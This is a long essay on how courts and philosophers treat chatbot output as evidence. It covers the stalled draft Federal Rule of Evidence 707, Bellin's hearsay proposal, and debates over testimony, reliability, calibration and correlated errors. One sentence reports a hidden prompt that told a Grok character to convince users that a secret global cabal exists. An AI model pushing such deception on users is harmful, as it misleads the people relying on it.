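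Eric Goldman objected to any special rule for AI. Expert witnesses must already explain their method. An expert who works out investment returns in Excel probably has to hand over the file, so that opponents can examine the assumptions and redo the sums. One who asks a chatbot has to disclose the chatbot and the questions. Goldman concluded on his blog that a general reminder to "show their work" would have been enough. He added that this calculation needed neither AI nor an expert, because a calculator or a spreadsheet could do it.

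Goldman seems right about Ranson's evidence. A spreadsheet with one row for each year would have shown every return, and anybody could have checked the returns and the multiplication. Ranson could produce nothing comparable for Copilot, so the ordinary duty to explain a method would have been enough to keep its figure out. The separate rule mainly gives the other side earlier warning. But the ordinary duty falls on expert witnesses, and a non-expert may also want to tell a court what a chatbot answered.

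### Evidence without an expert

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party offering an expert must show that the testimony will help the judge or jury, that it rests on sufficient facts, that its methods are reliable, and that the expert has applied them reliably to the case. The same requirements apply when the expert relies on AI.

The requirements are much less clear when no expert is involved. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reproduces an example from Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, in which a victim or a police officer testifies that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant committed the crime. No rule squarely prevents this testimony. The witness claims no expertise and only reports what was on the screen.

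The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), made up of judges, lawyers and officials, had been studying the problem since 2023. In May 2025 it recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for public comment, and the draft appeared that August. Under the draft, "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert would have to meet the reliability requirements of Rule 702 if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The aim was to stop parties from avoiding those requirements by not calling an expert.

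### "Simple scientific instruments"

The August 2025 draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments" so that a witness who read a temperature off a thermometer would not have to prove that thermometers work. But critics objected that the phrase was vague, and it is unclear what "simple" refers to.

A chatbot may be one of the simplest instruments if "simple" refers to what the user has to do. If it refers to what happens inside, a calculator may not qualify, since even the Pentium's division depended on a lookup table that its owners had never heard of. "Simple" could also mean that the results are easy to check, as a quotient is by multiplying back. This meaning is closest to why people trust calculators, but the phrase doesn't specify it.

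Most commenters also thought "machine-generated" covered too much. Read literally, it could include faxes, emails and the data that police copy from a phone. Nobody needs an expert's opinion to read an email, even though a machine produced the copy in court.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, 59 of them by the February deadline. According to the minutes attached to its May report, three comments supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it because AI output often works like expert testimony. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law firm, liked the aim but argued the text would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. Several other critics also thought that setting conditions for AI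 evidence offered without an expert might be read as permission to omit the expert.

Testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for its hearing of 15 January criticized the draft for making readers translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms, and called for standards written for machines. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, advised against separate standards because many parties will present AI output through an expert, and the same evidence would then have to meet two different standards.

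Other opponents thought there was no need for a rule. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, argued that people anticipated a problem with parties offering AI evidence without an expert, but that it had not yet appeared in court. Judges also already had the power to ask for an expert. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also told the committee that the problem existed, especially in criminal cases.

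These positions are partly compatible. Prosecutors and defenders see different parts of the evidence, and a police officer who repeats a program's conclusion may not describe it as AI. A low number of reported disputes is therefore weak evidence that the practice is rare. It does suggest that judges have rarely had to rule on it, which makes it harder to write a rule that fits real cases.

### The redraft of May 2026

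On 7 May 2026 the committee discussed a redraft that replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and dropped the exemption for simple instruments. Its definition of artificial intelligence, taken from a federal statute, covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. This probably excludes a thermometer that only displays a temperature, but it is less clear whether it excludes a thermostat, which turns the heating on when the room gets cold.

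The redraft also excludes facts open to judicial notice. Under an existing rule, a court can accept a fact without proof if nobody could reasonably dispute it, either because it is generally known or because anyone can readily establish it from a source of unquestioned accuracy. The committee's example was the distance between two places on Google Maps, which courts already accept in this way. This exclusion works better than one based on how simple the device is, because it depends on how firmly people can rely on the result. Shapiro objected that judicial notice is too subjective to protect accepted technologies. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who had helped develop the rule, expected courts to agree after a while on which technologies qualify.

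Committee members compared three versions of the redraft and preferred the least strict. It ordinarily requires a party to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Of the other two versions, one always required an expert to establish that the AI was reliable, and the other also required an expert to appear at the trial. The redraft also requires reasonable notice to the other side.

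A note attached to the redraft lists what a judge would usually consider:

- whether the inputs are sufficient, including whether the training data represent the people the case is about
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent evaluators have tested the system, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it
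- whether the opposing party has received enough information about how and why it works

Ranson's use of Copilot would have done badly on this list, since he had no record of his question and offered no tests of how Copilot handles investment returns. However, Rule 707 would not have applied to him, because he testified as an expert and in a state court. States do often model their rules of evidence on the federal ones.

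The list treats reproducibility as one consideration among several, which seems right, since a flawed Pentium gave the same wrong quotients every time. Validation on similar questions is more informative, because a system's reliability depends on the kind of question. Reliability also depends on the version, as GPT-4's answers about prime numbers showed. A court would therefore need to know which version was tested. The list doesn't explicitly mention versions, although checklists for authors of medical studies already do.

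According to the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. That would exclude much of what language models produce, but the note also allows a party to rely on an expert's account of how the developers trained the system and on validation studies showing that it seldom makes mistakes. A court could therefore accept a system with a proven record even though nobody can follow each step from the weights to the answer.

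### Copying a phone and interpreting it

The discussion of Cellebrite, whose tools police use to copy data from phones, showed why it is hard to sort devices into instruments and AI. Owens thought that an extraction that only mirrors a phone might need no expert. If police then feed the copied data into an AI tool that looks for patterns or infers relationships, the result is closer to an opinion and needs different treatment. Roth drew the same distinction between extracting the data and working out who the owner's key contacts are. She noted that under the existing rules, a judge could admit such an inference through a non-expert witness without examining its reliability.

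The same product can therefore be an instrument for one purpose and something like an expert for another. The redraft allows for this by applying only where a person giving the same evidence would have to be an expert. It would not cover a witness's report that Copilot gave 408 for 17 × 24, even though Copilot is an AI system, because no court needs an expert to multiply two numbers. But if a witness reports that Copilot identified the most likely suspect, that conclusion either requires expertise or should not be in evidence at all.

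The growth of the Vanguard fund falls between these. If Goldman is right that nobody needs an expert to compute it, a Copilot answer to Schopf's question might fall outside the rule. An estimate of damages would still be covered, because it also requires judging when Susan Weber should have sold the house, what it would have sold for and where she would have put the money. The test is better than "simple", but a judge must still decide how much of a calculation is arithmetic.

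Even evidence that meets the redraft's conditions would be hard to challenge at trial, because lawyers can't cross-examine a program. The note suggests that the opposing party could introduce its own data or experts, or show that the system had given inconsistent answers before, much as Schopf did with the three runs. The note also recommends that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

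### The October symposium and the stalled rule

In May the committee decided unanimously to discuss the redraft with technical experts and practising lawyers at a symposium in the autumn, rather than send it out for another round of comment. The symposium would also cover a draft rule on deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or documents that look genuine. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, described this as agreeing "to dramatically delay action".

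U.S. Courts' *Meetings and Hearings of the Rules Committees* lists the committee's autumn meeting for 15 October 2026 in Boston. The symposium was meant to examine whether the two rules were necessary and, if so, how to word them. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that speaks for companies and their defence lawyers, wanted it to cover more than admission. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, the group asked whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. The version the committee preferred in May would allow a trial without one, since it may require an expert to persuade the judge but not to appear before the jury.

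By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The article cited concerns about the burden on lawyers, how slowly rules change compared with the technology, and how to define AI.

Rule 707 is therefore still a draft, and federal judges must use the existing rules. The committee's next meeting is on 14 April 2027. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version of the rule more than three years from taking effect, as of May 2026. An AI product may go through several model versions in that time, so a rule that named particular products or techniques would probably be out of date before it took effect.

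### Bellin's hearsay proposal

Bellin proposes to address the gap by extending the definition of hearsay, which now covers only statements by people, to statements by AI. Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof that what it states is true. A witness generally can't testify that a neighbour named the culprit, because the neighbour is not there to answer questions. Under Bellin's definition, a police officer could not simply repeat ChatGPT's conclusion either. According to Legal Theory Blog, this would not exclude all AI statements, because hearsay law already has ways to separate evidence that courts should admit from evidence they should not.

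The committee had considered the hearsay rule but, unlike Bellin, thought it was probably the wrong tool. The remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. But courts already admit some hearsay without cross-examination when the circumstances give enough reason to trust it, so Bellin's proposal doesn't depend on cross-examining a chatbot.

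An advantage of the proposal is that it starts with the case that worries both sides, a witness who says "ChatGPT told me". It would still need to define an AI statement, since no judge would want to treat a thermometer reading as hearsay. A chatbot that passes a multiplication to a calculator and reports the result would again be hard to classify.

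## Whether a reader can know something because a language model said it

Bellin's hearsay proposal would make courts treat a chatbot's answer like a statement by somebody absent from the courtroom. Before ChatGPT existed, philosophers had already begun to ask whether a machine can be such a speaker. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, illustrates the difficulty with two cases. In one, a person asks a friend who the 39th president of the United States was, hears "Jimmy Carter, isn't it?" and believes it. In the other, the person types the question into ChatGPT and gets the same name. The answer is true both times, and most people would agree that the person who asked the friend now knows it. The dispute is about whether the person who asked ChatGPT also knows it, and why.

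People already learn from devices and from one another. An instrument-based belief is one that a person forms by reading a device such as a thermometer or a calculator. In testimony, a speaker tells people something and can be held answerable for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out that much of what people know about history, science, politics and one another comes from testimony.

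### Reading a chatbot like a thermometer

The philosopher Ernest Sosa set out an influential account of knowledge from instruments in 2006. In Iizuka's summary, the instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have some good reason to assume so, such as having seen it work many times or having heard from others that it does. The user doesn't need to know how it works. Sosa applied the same account to speakers, because language is an instrument too and hearers depend on its regular connection with the truth. On this view, the friend and ChatGPT are sources of the same kind, to be judged by how reliably they give the right name.

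Sanford Goldberg disagrees, arguing in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief* that relying on a speaker differs from relying on a mere mechanism such as a clock. As Gerken explains in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, when Goldberg assesses whether a hearer's belief came from a reliable process, he counts the speaker's own thinking as part of that process. If a friend was only guessing, the listener's belief is badly founded, however good her reasons for trusting him. A thermometer does no thinking, so a belief based on it is only as good as the reader's own grounds for relying on it. If ChatGPT is a mere instrument in this sense, a user who has no idea how often it gets presidents right has a poor basis for believing it about Carter.

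Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, object to both halves of Sosa's account. People say so many false things that we could learn nothing from testimony if learning from it depended on speakers being generally reliable. No instrument is perfectly reliable either. Even the atomic clocks behind standard time tick at slightly different rates, so the International Bureau of Weights and Measures takes a weighted average of them, and people recalibrate the ones that stray too far.

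Iizuka answers the point about clocks by arguing that someone who sees 1:55:06 normally believes that it is about 1:55, and an error of a fraction of a second doesn't make that belief false. Rounding Copilot's totals to $950,000 relied on the same idea. But it helps little with most chatbot errors, such as answering "Ronald Reagan" to the question about the 39th president, because those answers aren't even approximately right.

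Another objection is that theories of instruments leave out what sentences mean. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, contrasts a chatbot with a fuel gauge, where the amount of fuel in the tank causes the needle's position. These theories cover whether the gauge and the driver's eyes work properly, but offer little help with a source that produces statements about any subject. Sosa's supporters can reply that he requires reliability, whatever the mechanism. That partly answers the objection, but no single figure can describe a chatbot's reliability as it can for a fuel gauge, which gives only one kind of reading.

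### Whether a machine can testify

Wheeler (2020), in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots*, argues that at least some robots can testify. The usual view is that only people can, because a testifier must have intentions, bear responsibility and be open to trust. Elizabeth Fricker, for example, calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony". Yet she accepts that travellers have no less reason to believe the departure times after discovering that a machine is announcing them.

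Freiman and Miller report Wheeler's objections to these requirements. Pupils can learn about evolution from a creationist teacher who doesn't believe in it, so a speaker need not believe what she says. People also learn from conversations they overhear, so the speaker need not intend to inform them. On responsibility, Wheeler imagines that Jim steals a diamond and Jill buys it from him without asking questions. Jill is guilty of trading in stolen goods but not of his theft. By this analogy, the rules for speakers differ from the rules for believers, so even if a machine is exempt from the rules for speakers, that doesn't settle whether a person is justified in believing it.

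Goldberg's best reply is about who vouches for a particular statement. When Sam takes his daughter's temperature and reads 38.2°C, the thermometer's maker has vouched for the thermometer in general but not for that reading, whereas Penny vouches for the specific thing she says when she tells Sam that the clinic is open. Freiman and Miller answer with a story in which a constable asks how his wife is. His question passes through a paperboy, a woman hanging out washing and a neighbour, and the reply "She's fine" comes back the same way. The paperboy vouches only for repeating the message accurately, but the constable still learns how his wife is.

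The story is weaker support for trusting chatbots than it seems, because the constable's wife, at the end of the chain, vouches for the answer. The chain behind a chatbot's answer may lead to a historian who checked the date of Carter's inauguration, to a satirical website, or to nobody at all if the model made up a plausible detail. The reader can't tell which from the answer alone.

Wheeler and Philip Nickel add that a machine can only assert something if it can be insincere. Iizuka doubted that ChatGPT could be. Nickel's version of the condition is easier to meet, since he thinks a machine speaks insincerely if its function is to report the truth and its designer deliberately programs it to do otherwise. Freiman and Miller mention call centres whose recorded messages may give callers a false place in the queue to keep them waiting. The hidden prompt that told one of Grok's characters to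 convince users that a secret global cabal exists might qualify too, at least if users took the character for a source of information. But in both cases the people who wrote the message or prompt are the insincere ones, so the condition is better at identifying a responsible human than at showing that the machine is a speaker.

Freiman and Miller think requiring insincerity is too strict, because a simple flight announcement would fail that requirement. They propose the term "quasi-testimony" instead. A machine's words are quasi-testimony if people designed it to produce them in a way that sufficiently resembles human testimony, and if the words conform to a norm like the one that would apply to a human speaker in the same situation. For an airport announcement, the norm is to give the right gate.

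ChatGPT resembles a human speaker far more closely than a loudspeaker does. Freiman and Miller wrote in 2020 that computers, unlike people, can't easily switch between contexts, and that difference has since disappeared. But their definition of quasi-testimony also requires the output to conform to the norm, and on some subjects chatbots often fail to tell the truth. We would have to know how well the chatbot answers questions like the one about Carter before we could call its answer quasi-testimony, and we wanted the category to help us judge exactly that.

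### A third category

By 2023 Freiman had come to think that neither existing category, testimony or instrument-based belief, fits. He proposed a third, technology-based beliefs, which come from a non-human source, like instrument-based beliefs, but have content expressed in natural language, like testimony. Christopher Green argues instead that machine testimony really is testimony, because the hearer uses the same abilities and has the same experience with a person and a machine. Freiman objects that calling it testimony would mean attributing intentions and trustworthiness to machines.

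He also rejects the idea that a chatbot's answer is the joint testimony of everyone whose writing it was trained on. Those people never intended to answer the question about Carter, and crediting them would obscure the responsibility of the engineers and companies that built the system.

Iizuka points out that Freiman doesn't say when a technology-based belief is justified or counts as knowledge. This gap is serious because a ChatGPT user who learns that her belief about Carter is technology-based still doesn't know whether to keep it. Freiman's new category could still be useful if it stopped people from assuming that a fluent answer has a person behind it. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, likewise argues that the principles that entitle scientists to rely on deep learning are new to philosophy.

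Iizuka would classify beliefs by how the reader treats the answer. Readers who take it at face value treat the chatbot as a testifier, and readers who interpret it treat the chatbot as an instrument. The doctors in the bromide case interpreted their blood analyser's false chloride reading as a clue to the poison. Similarly, a reader who knows that a model's training data ended in January 2026 can learn from the false answer "Saturn has 274 moons" that astronomers had confirmed 274 by then.

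### Words that nobody answers for

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a widely discussed essay on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, TsviBT (2025) argues that two identical texts can deserve different responses if different processes produced them. Somebody who asserts a claim stakes some reputation on it. Others can track how often that person is right about mathematics or medicine, ask what a term means, and trace the claim to whoever first had evidence for it. According to the essay, nobody can do this with generated text, because no author had the thought. It concludes that people should not share such text as if someone had written it.

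Several commenters objected that the essay underestimates the models, which can look things up, run code and correct themselves. TsviBT replied that the investigation that matters creates new and interesting concepts, and that this kind did not. That reply looks much weaker now that a model has proved the Unique Games Conjecture with a construction that was new even to a specialist.

The point about reputation doesn't depend on what the models can do. One commenter says that even if a model has a mind, its text is not the testimony of the person who posts it. Another compares posting it to passing off a ghostwriter's work as one's own.

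Another commenter imagines two posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that anyone can verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The other collects Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. If a language model turns out to have written both, the number is still as valuable as before because readers can check it themselves, but the accounts are worthless because the only reason to believe them was that witnesses had given them.

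Most questions that people ask chatbots fall between these two. A reader could check in a minute who the 39th president was, but asks the chatbot to save looking it up. A thermometer's maker vouches for the thermometer in general, but the company behind a chatbot doesn't necessarily vouch for its answers. In the bromide case, OpenAI pointed to terms under which users should not rely on its output as their only source.

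### Understanding the reasons

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, thinks that even reliable output falls short of the best kind of knowledge, reflective knowledge, which requires access to the reasons that make a belief true or likely. For example, someone who follows the proof that transfinite numbers exist has reflective knowledge of this, while someone who merely accepts that the proof is reliable does not. Hila argues that language models reliably pass on what people have already justified, but don't have the justification themselves. People who settle for the models' answers may therefore stop understanding things and eventually lose the ability to notice errors.

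An obvious objection is that almost nobody has reasons of this kind for most of what they believe. Commuters cross bridges without checking the engineers' equations. Hila accepts this but argues that a society can divide the work. Experts must understand the reasons in their own field, while everyone else must keep judging whether their sources are reliable. By this standard, the ChatGPT user need not study the archives of the Carter administration, but she needs some basis for thinking that ChatGPT is a good source on presidents.

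The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder case for Hila. Even the mathematician who released it had not mastered all of it, but several independent programs have checked every step. People have good reasons to trust those programs, so they can judge the source without understanding the whole proof. The Unique Games proof also contradicts the claim that models only transmit what people have already justified. Hila's worry about lost understanding may still be correct, but it concerns the effects on a society over many years. A reader today can know from a chatbot who the 39th president was, even if the habit of asking chatbots does harm in the long run.

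*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) takes a position closer to Sosa's. It holds that a system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. It also holds that people should have evidence of the system's competence and ways to show that an answer is false before they trust it.

### Ninety-five per cent of which questions?

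Applying most of these positions requires knowing how often the answers are true. That isn't surprising, since reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, is the dominant view in contemporary analytic epistemology, according to Fricker's *Unreliable Testimony*. Fricker credits Alvin Goldman's work for its success.

One objection is that a model produces true and false sentences in the same way. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a model follows probabilities learned from text, so its output matches the facts only when those probabilities happen to match them or something outside the model constrains it. But if the probabilities match the facts in 98 cases out of 100 on a given kind of question, and continue to do so on new questions, the match is no accident.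 Training on text that people wrote about the world can explain the match. The mercury in a thermometer also expands in the same way whether the scale is right or wrong, and we still learn the temperature from a thermometer with an accurate scale.

A better-known difficulty with reliability is what philosophers call the generality problem. Every answer belongs to many kinds, and the model may be more accurate on some kinds than on others. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and gets 95 per cent right. Five hundred of the questions are about which medicines people can safely take together, and 100 of those involve a drug approved after the model's training cutoff.

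| Kind of question | Number asked | Right answers | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |
| Everything except combining medicines | 9,500 | 9,150 | 96.3% |
| Combining medicines | 500 | 350 | 70% |
| Combining medicines, older drugs only | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Combining medicines, including a new drug | 100 | 30 | 30% |

When a patient asks a language model about a new drug, the process that produces the answer can correctly be described as 95, 70 or 30 per cent reliable, depending on whether the figure covers all questions, questions about medicines or questions about new drugs. The company will probably advertise the first figure, but the patient should care about the third. Questions about medicines make up only 5 per cent of all questions but 30 per cent of the errors, so a good overall score can easily hide those errors.

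Narrowing the description further eventually makes it useless. If the kind includes only this one answer, its reliability is 100 per cent when the answer is true and zero when it is false, so "reliable" just means "true". A sensible choice is the narrowest kind that the user can recognise before knowing the answer and that somebody has tested on enough questions. Narrower kinds fit the question better, but there is usually less evidence about them. The patient can recognise that a drug is new, for example, but a test of only 40 questions about new drugs would give a score with a standard error of about seven percentage points.

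The same problem affects a model's own statements of confidence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, explain that a model is calibrated if, for example, the claims it rates as 80 per cent probable are true 80 per cent of the time. Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking it for a figure, by reading the probability it assigns to the word "True", or by asking a question repeatedly and counting how often it gives the same answer. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, they put its confidence in that answer at about 95 per cent. Keeling and Street doubt that these methods reveal what a model really believes, if it believes anything. A reader can set that doubt aside, because a well-calibrated figure is useful however the model arrives at it.

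A model can be calibrated over all questions and still be overconfident on some subjects, so a reader needs its stated confidence to fall when its accuracy does. If the invented model attached "95 per cent sure" to each of its 10,000 answers, it would be perfectly calibrated overall but overconfident by 25 points about combining medicines.

### The strongest evidence for trust

In recent tests, some systems have been very accurate on some kinds of question. In October 2026, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, from Microsoft AI, reported on MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83 per cent of the time, while generalist physicians who could use reference materials were right 36 per cent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 per cent and the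 physicians scored 47 per cent.

If a patient's belief is well founded when it rests on a physician's diagnosis, it seems no less well founded when it rests on the diagnosis of a system that does much better on the same cases. But a system that is right 83 per cent of the time is still wrong about one time in six. Its diagnosis may be the best available basis for choosing a treatment and still not give anyone knowledge of what the patient has. These scores also apply to a process in which the system collects the information it needs, which differs from typing two symptoms into an ordinary chatbot. When the doctors in the bromide case asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its reply included no question about why they wanted to know.

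In *TheoPhysEval*, published the same month, Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 well-defined research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. Its final answer was right on 49. The problems were unpublished, so the model could not have memorized the solutions. With only 50 questions, its true accuracy on such problems could plausibly be from about 89 to nearly 100 per cent.

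Several of the model's answers to these problems were at first marked wrong because they differed from the experts' solutions, but the model was right and the answer key was wrong. A physicist who always preferred the expert's answer to the model's would have ended up with false beliefs. Mistakes like these also mean that a test can underestimate a model that is better than the test's writers. Anyone with the training can confirm a mistake in a physics solution by redoing the calculation, but mistakes in an answer key about nutrition or recent history may be much harder to confirm.

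Readers can also improve on a source by rejecting some of its answers. Iizuka works this out for a model that is right a share *a* of the time and a reader who correctly judges a share *b* of both its true and its false answers. The share of the reader's resulting beliefs that are true is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If a model is right 60 per cent of the time and a reader correctly judges whether its answers are true 90 per cent of the time, then out of 100 answers she accepts 54 true ones and four false ones. About 93 per cent of the beliefs she gets from the model are therefore true. A reader who can only guess gains nothing, because she accepts about 30 true answers and 20 false ones, which is still 60 per cent true.

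Iizuka admits that nobody knows how well people can filter out AI's errors, which may not be as noticeable as those of human speakers. People who ask about something they don't know will often be close to guessing whether the answer is right. Quattrociocchi and colleagues worry that fluent answers make readers feel that they know something and stop evaluating what they read, in which case even experts won't use their ability to filter out errors.

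### When five answers agree

Asking again, or asking other chatbots, seems an easy way to check. Suppose that five chatbots are each right 90 per cent of the time on a kind of yes-or-no question, and that all five give the same answer. If their errors are independent, all five are right with a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, and all five are wrong with a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Given that they agree, the probability that they are right is

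0.9⁵ / (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵) ≈ 0.99998.

If five chatbots make errors independently and all give the same answer, the chance of error falls from one in ten to about one in 59,000, which for most purposes is as good as proof. If they share all their errors, they always agree, and the chance of error is still one in ten, the same as with a single answer.

Real chatbots fall in between, and even a little reliance on shared sources makes their agreement much weaker evidence. If all five rely on the same source for one question in ten and are independent on the rest, the chance that a unanimous answer is wrong is about one in 63. In TsviBT's example, David thinks that Alice should be ostracized because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, so David mistakes one accusation for two.

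Different chatbots can make the same mistake because they learn from many of the same web pages. In May 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all named Francis as pope, weeks after his death. Repeated answers from a single model are even less independent, and the model's average score doesn't show how much repetition helps. A model that scores 90 per cent might answer every question correctly in nine runs out of ten, in which case five matching answers would be excellent evidence. But it might instead be always right on nine questions and always wrong on the tenth, in which case repetition would add nothing. GPT-4o mini was similarly consistent when it assessed retracted papers 30 times each, and never mentioned the retractions.

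Agreement between sources is most useful when they could have gone wrong in different ways. A chatbot's answer about Saturn is better supported if it matches NASA JPL's catalogue than if four other chatbots agree with it, although the catalogue alone would be enough.

### Whether disclosure is necessary or sufficient

Someone who learns about Carter from a friend isn't told where or when the friend read it, or how sure the friend was. People get correct directions from strangers, and children learn the capitals of Europe, without being told these things either. If knowledge from testimony required such disclosure, hardly anybody would have any, and it would be odd to require it only of chatbots.

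The same caution applies to safety, the requirement that the belief would not easily have been false. This requirement counts against many chatbot answers, because sampling the model again might have produced a different answer. But *Knowing Full Well from Testimony?* (2019) cites two kinds of situation in which a belief based on human testimony is unsafe but still seems to be knowledge. If those examples are right, a strict safety requirement would also rule out some knowledge people get from one another.

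People can judge other people's claims more easily because they have a lifetime of experience with how friends, salesmen and strangers go wrong, and they can ask the same friend again tomorrow. Experience with a chatbot is less useful for judging its later answers, because a new version may have replaced the old one, and good answers about presidents reveal little about its answers on medicines. Knowing the version, training cutoff and test results can make up for some of the missing experience.

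On Sosa's account, a person who relies on a chatbot without any of it may still know the answer, if the process is reliable and she has some good reason to assume so. But she can't show anyone else that she knows it. The court faced this problem with Copilot's total, and it is why disclosure matters more when other people have to rely on the answer.

Disclosure isn't enough either. In the invented Saturn example, a model gives the right number of moons in only 15 of 100 conversations. Someone could keep a complete record of its version, prompt, settings, date and full text, and the answer would still come from an unreliable process. A good record can even take away a reader's justification. The patient who trusted a chatbot because of its 95 per cent score loses that reason on learning from the record that it gets only 30 per cent of questions about new drugs right. This information is a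 defeater even if this particular answer is true.

The test results in a disclosure record come closest to justifying belief in a model's answer, but only if they cover the kind of question the reader asked. Most of the other fields help the reader decide whether those results apply. A score for one version of the model may not hold for the next, and a score from a test with web search on is weak evidence of how accurate an answer is without it.

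In March 2025, LessWrong adopted a policy to address a related problem, in which readers see a model's text under a person's name. The site lets members use AI as a writing or research assistant, but asks them not to post its output unedited or lightly edited. Members must add significant value of their own and vouch for everything they post, and they should leave out any information they haven't verified or don't understand.

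The policy requires a person to testify, so it doesn't depend on whether a model can. It also meets part of what Hila asks for, since whoever posts the material has to understand and check it. The rule works less well for results that nobody fully understands, such as the Riemann proof, where a member could honestly vouch for the checking but not for every step. It also doesn't help someone who asks a chatbot a question at home, because nobody else is there to vouch for the answer and she asked because she didn't know it.
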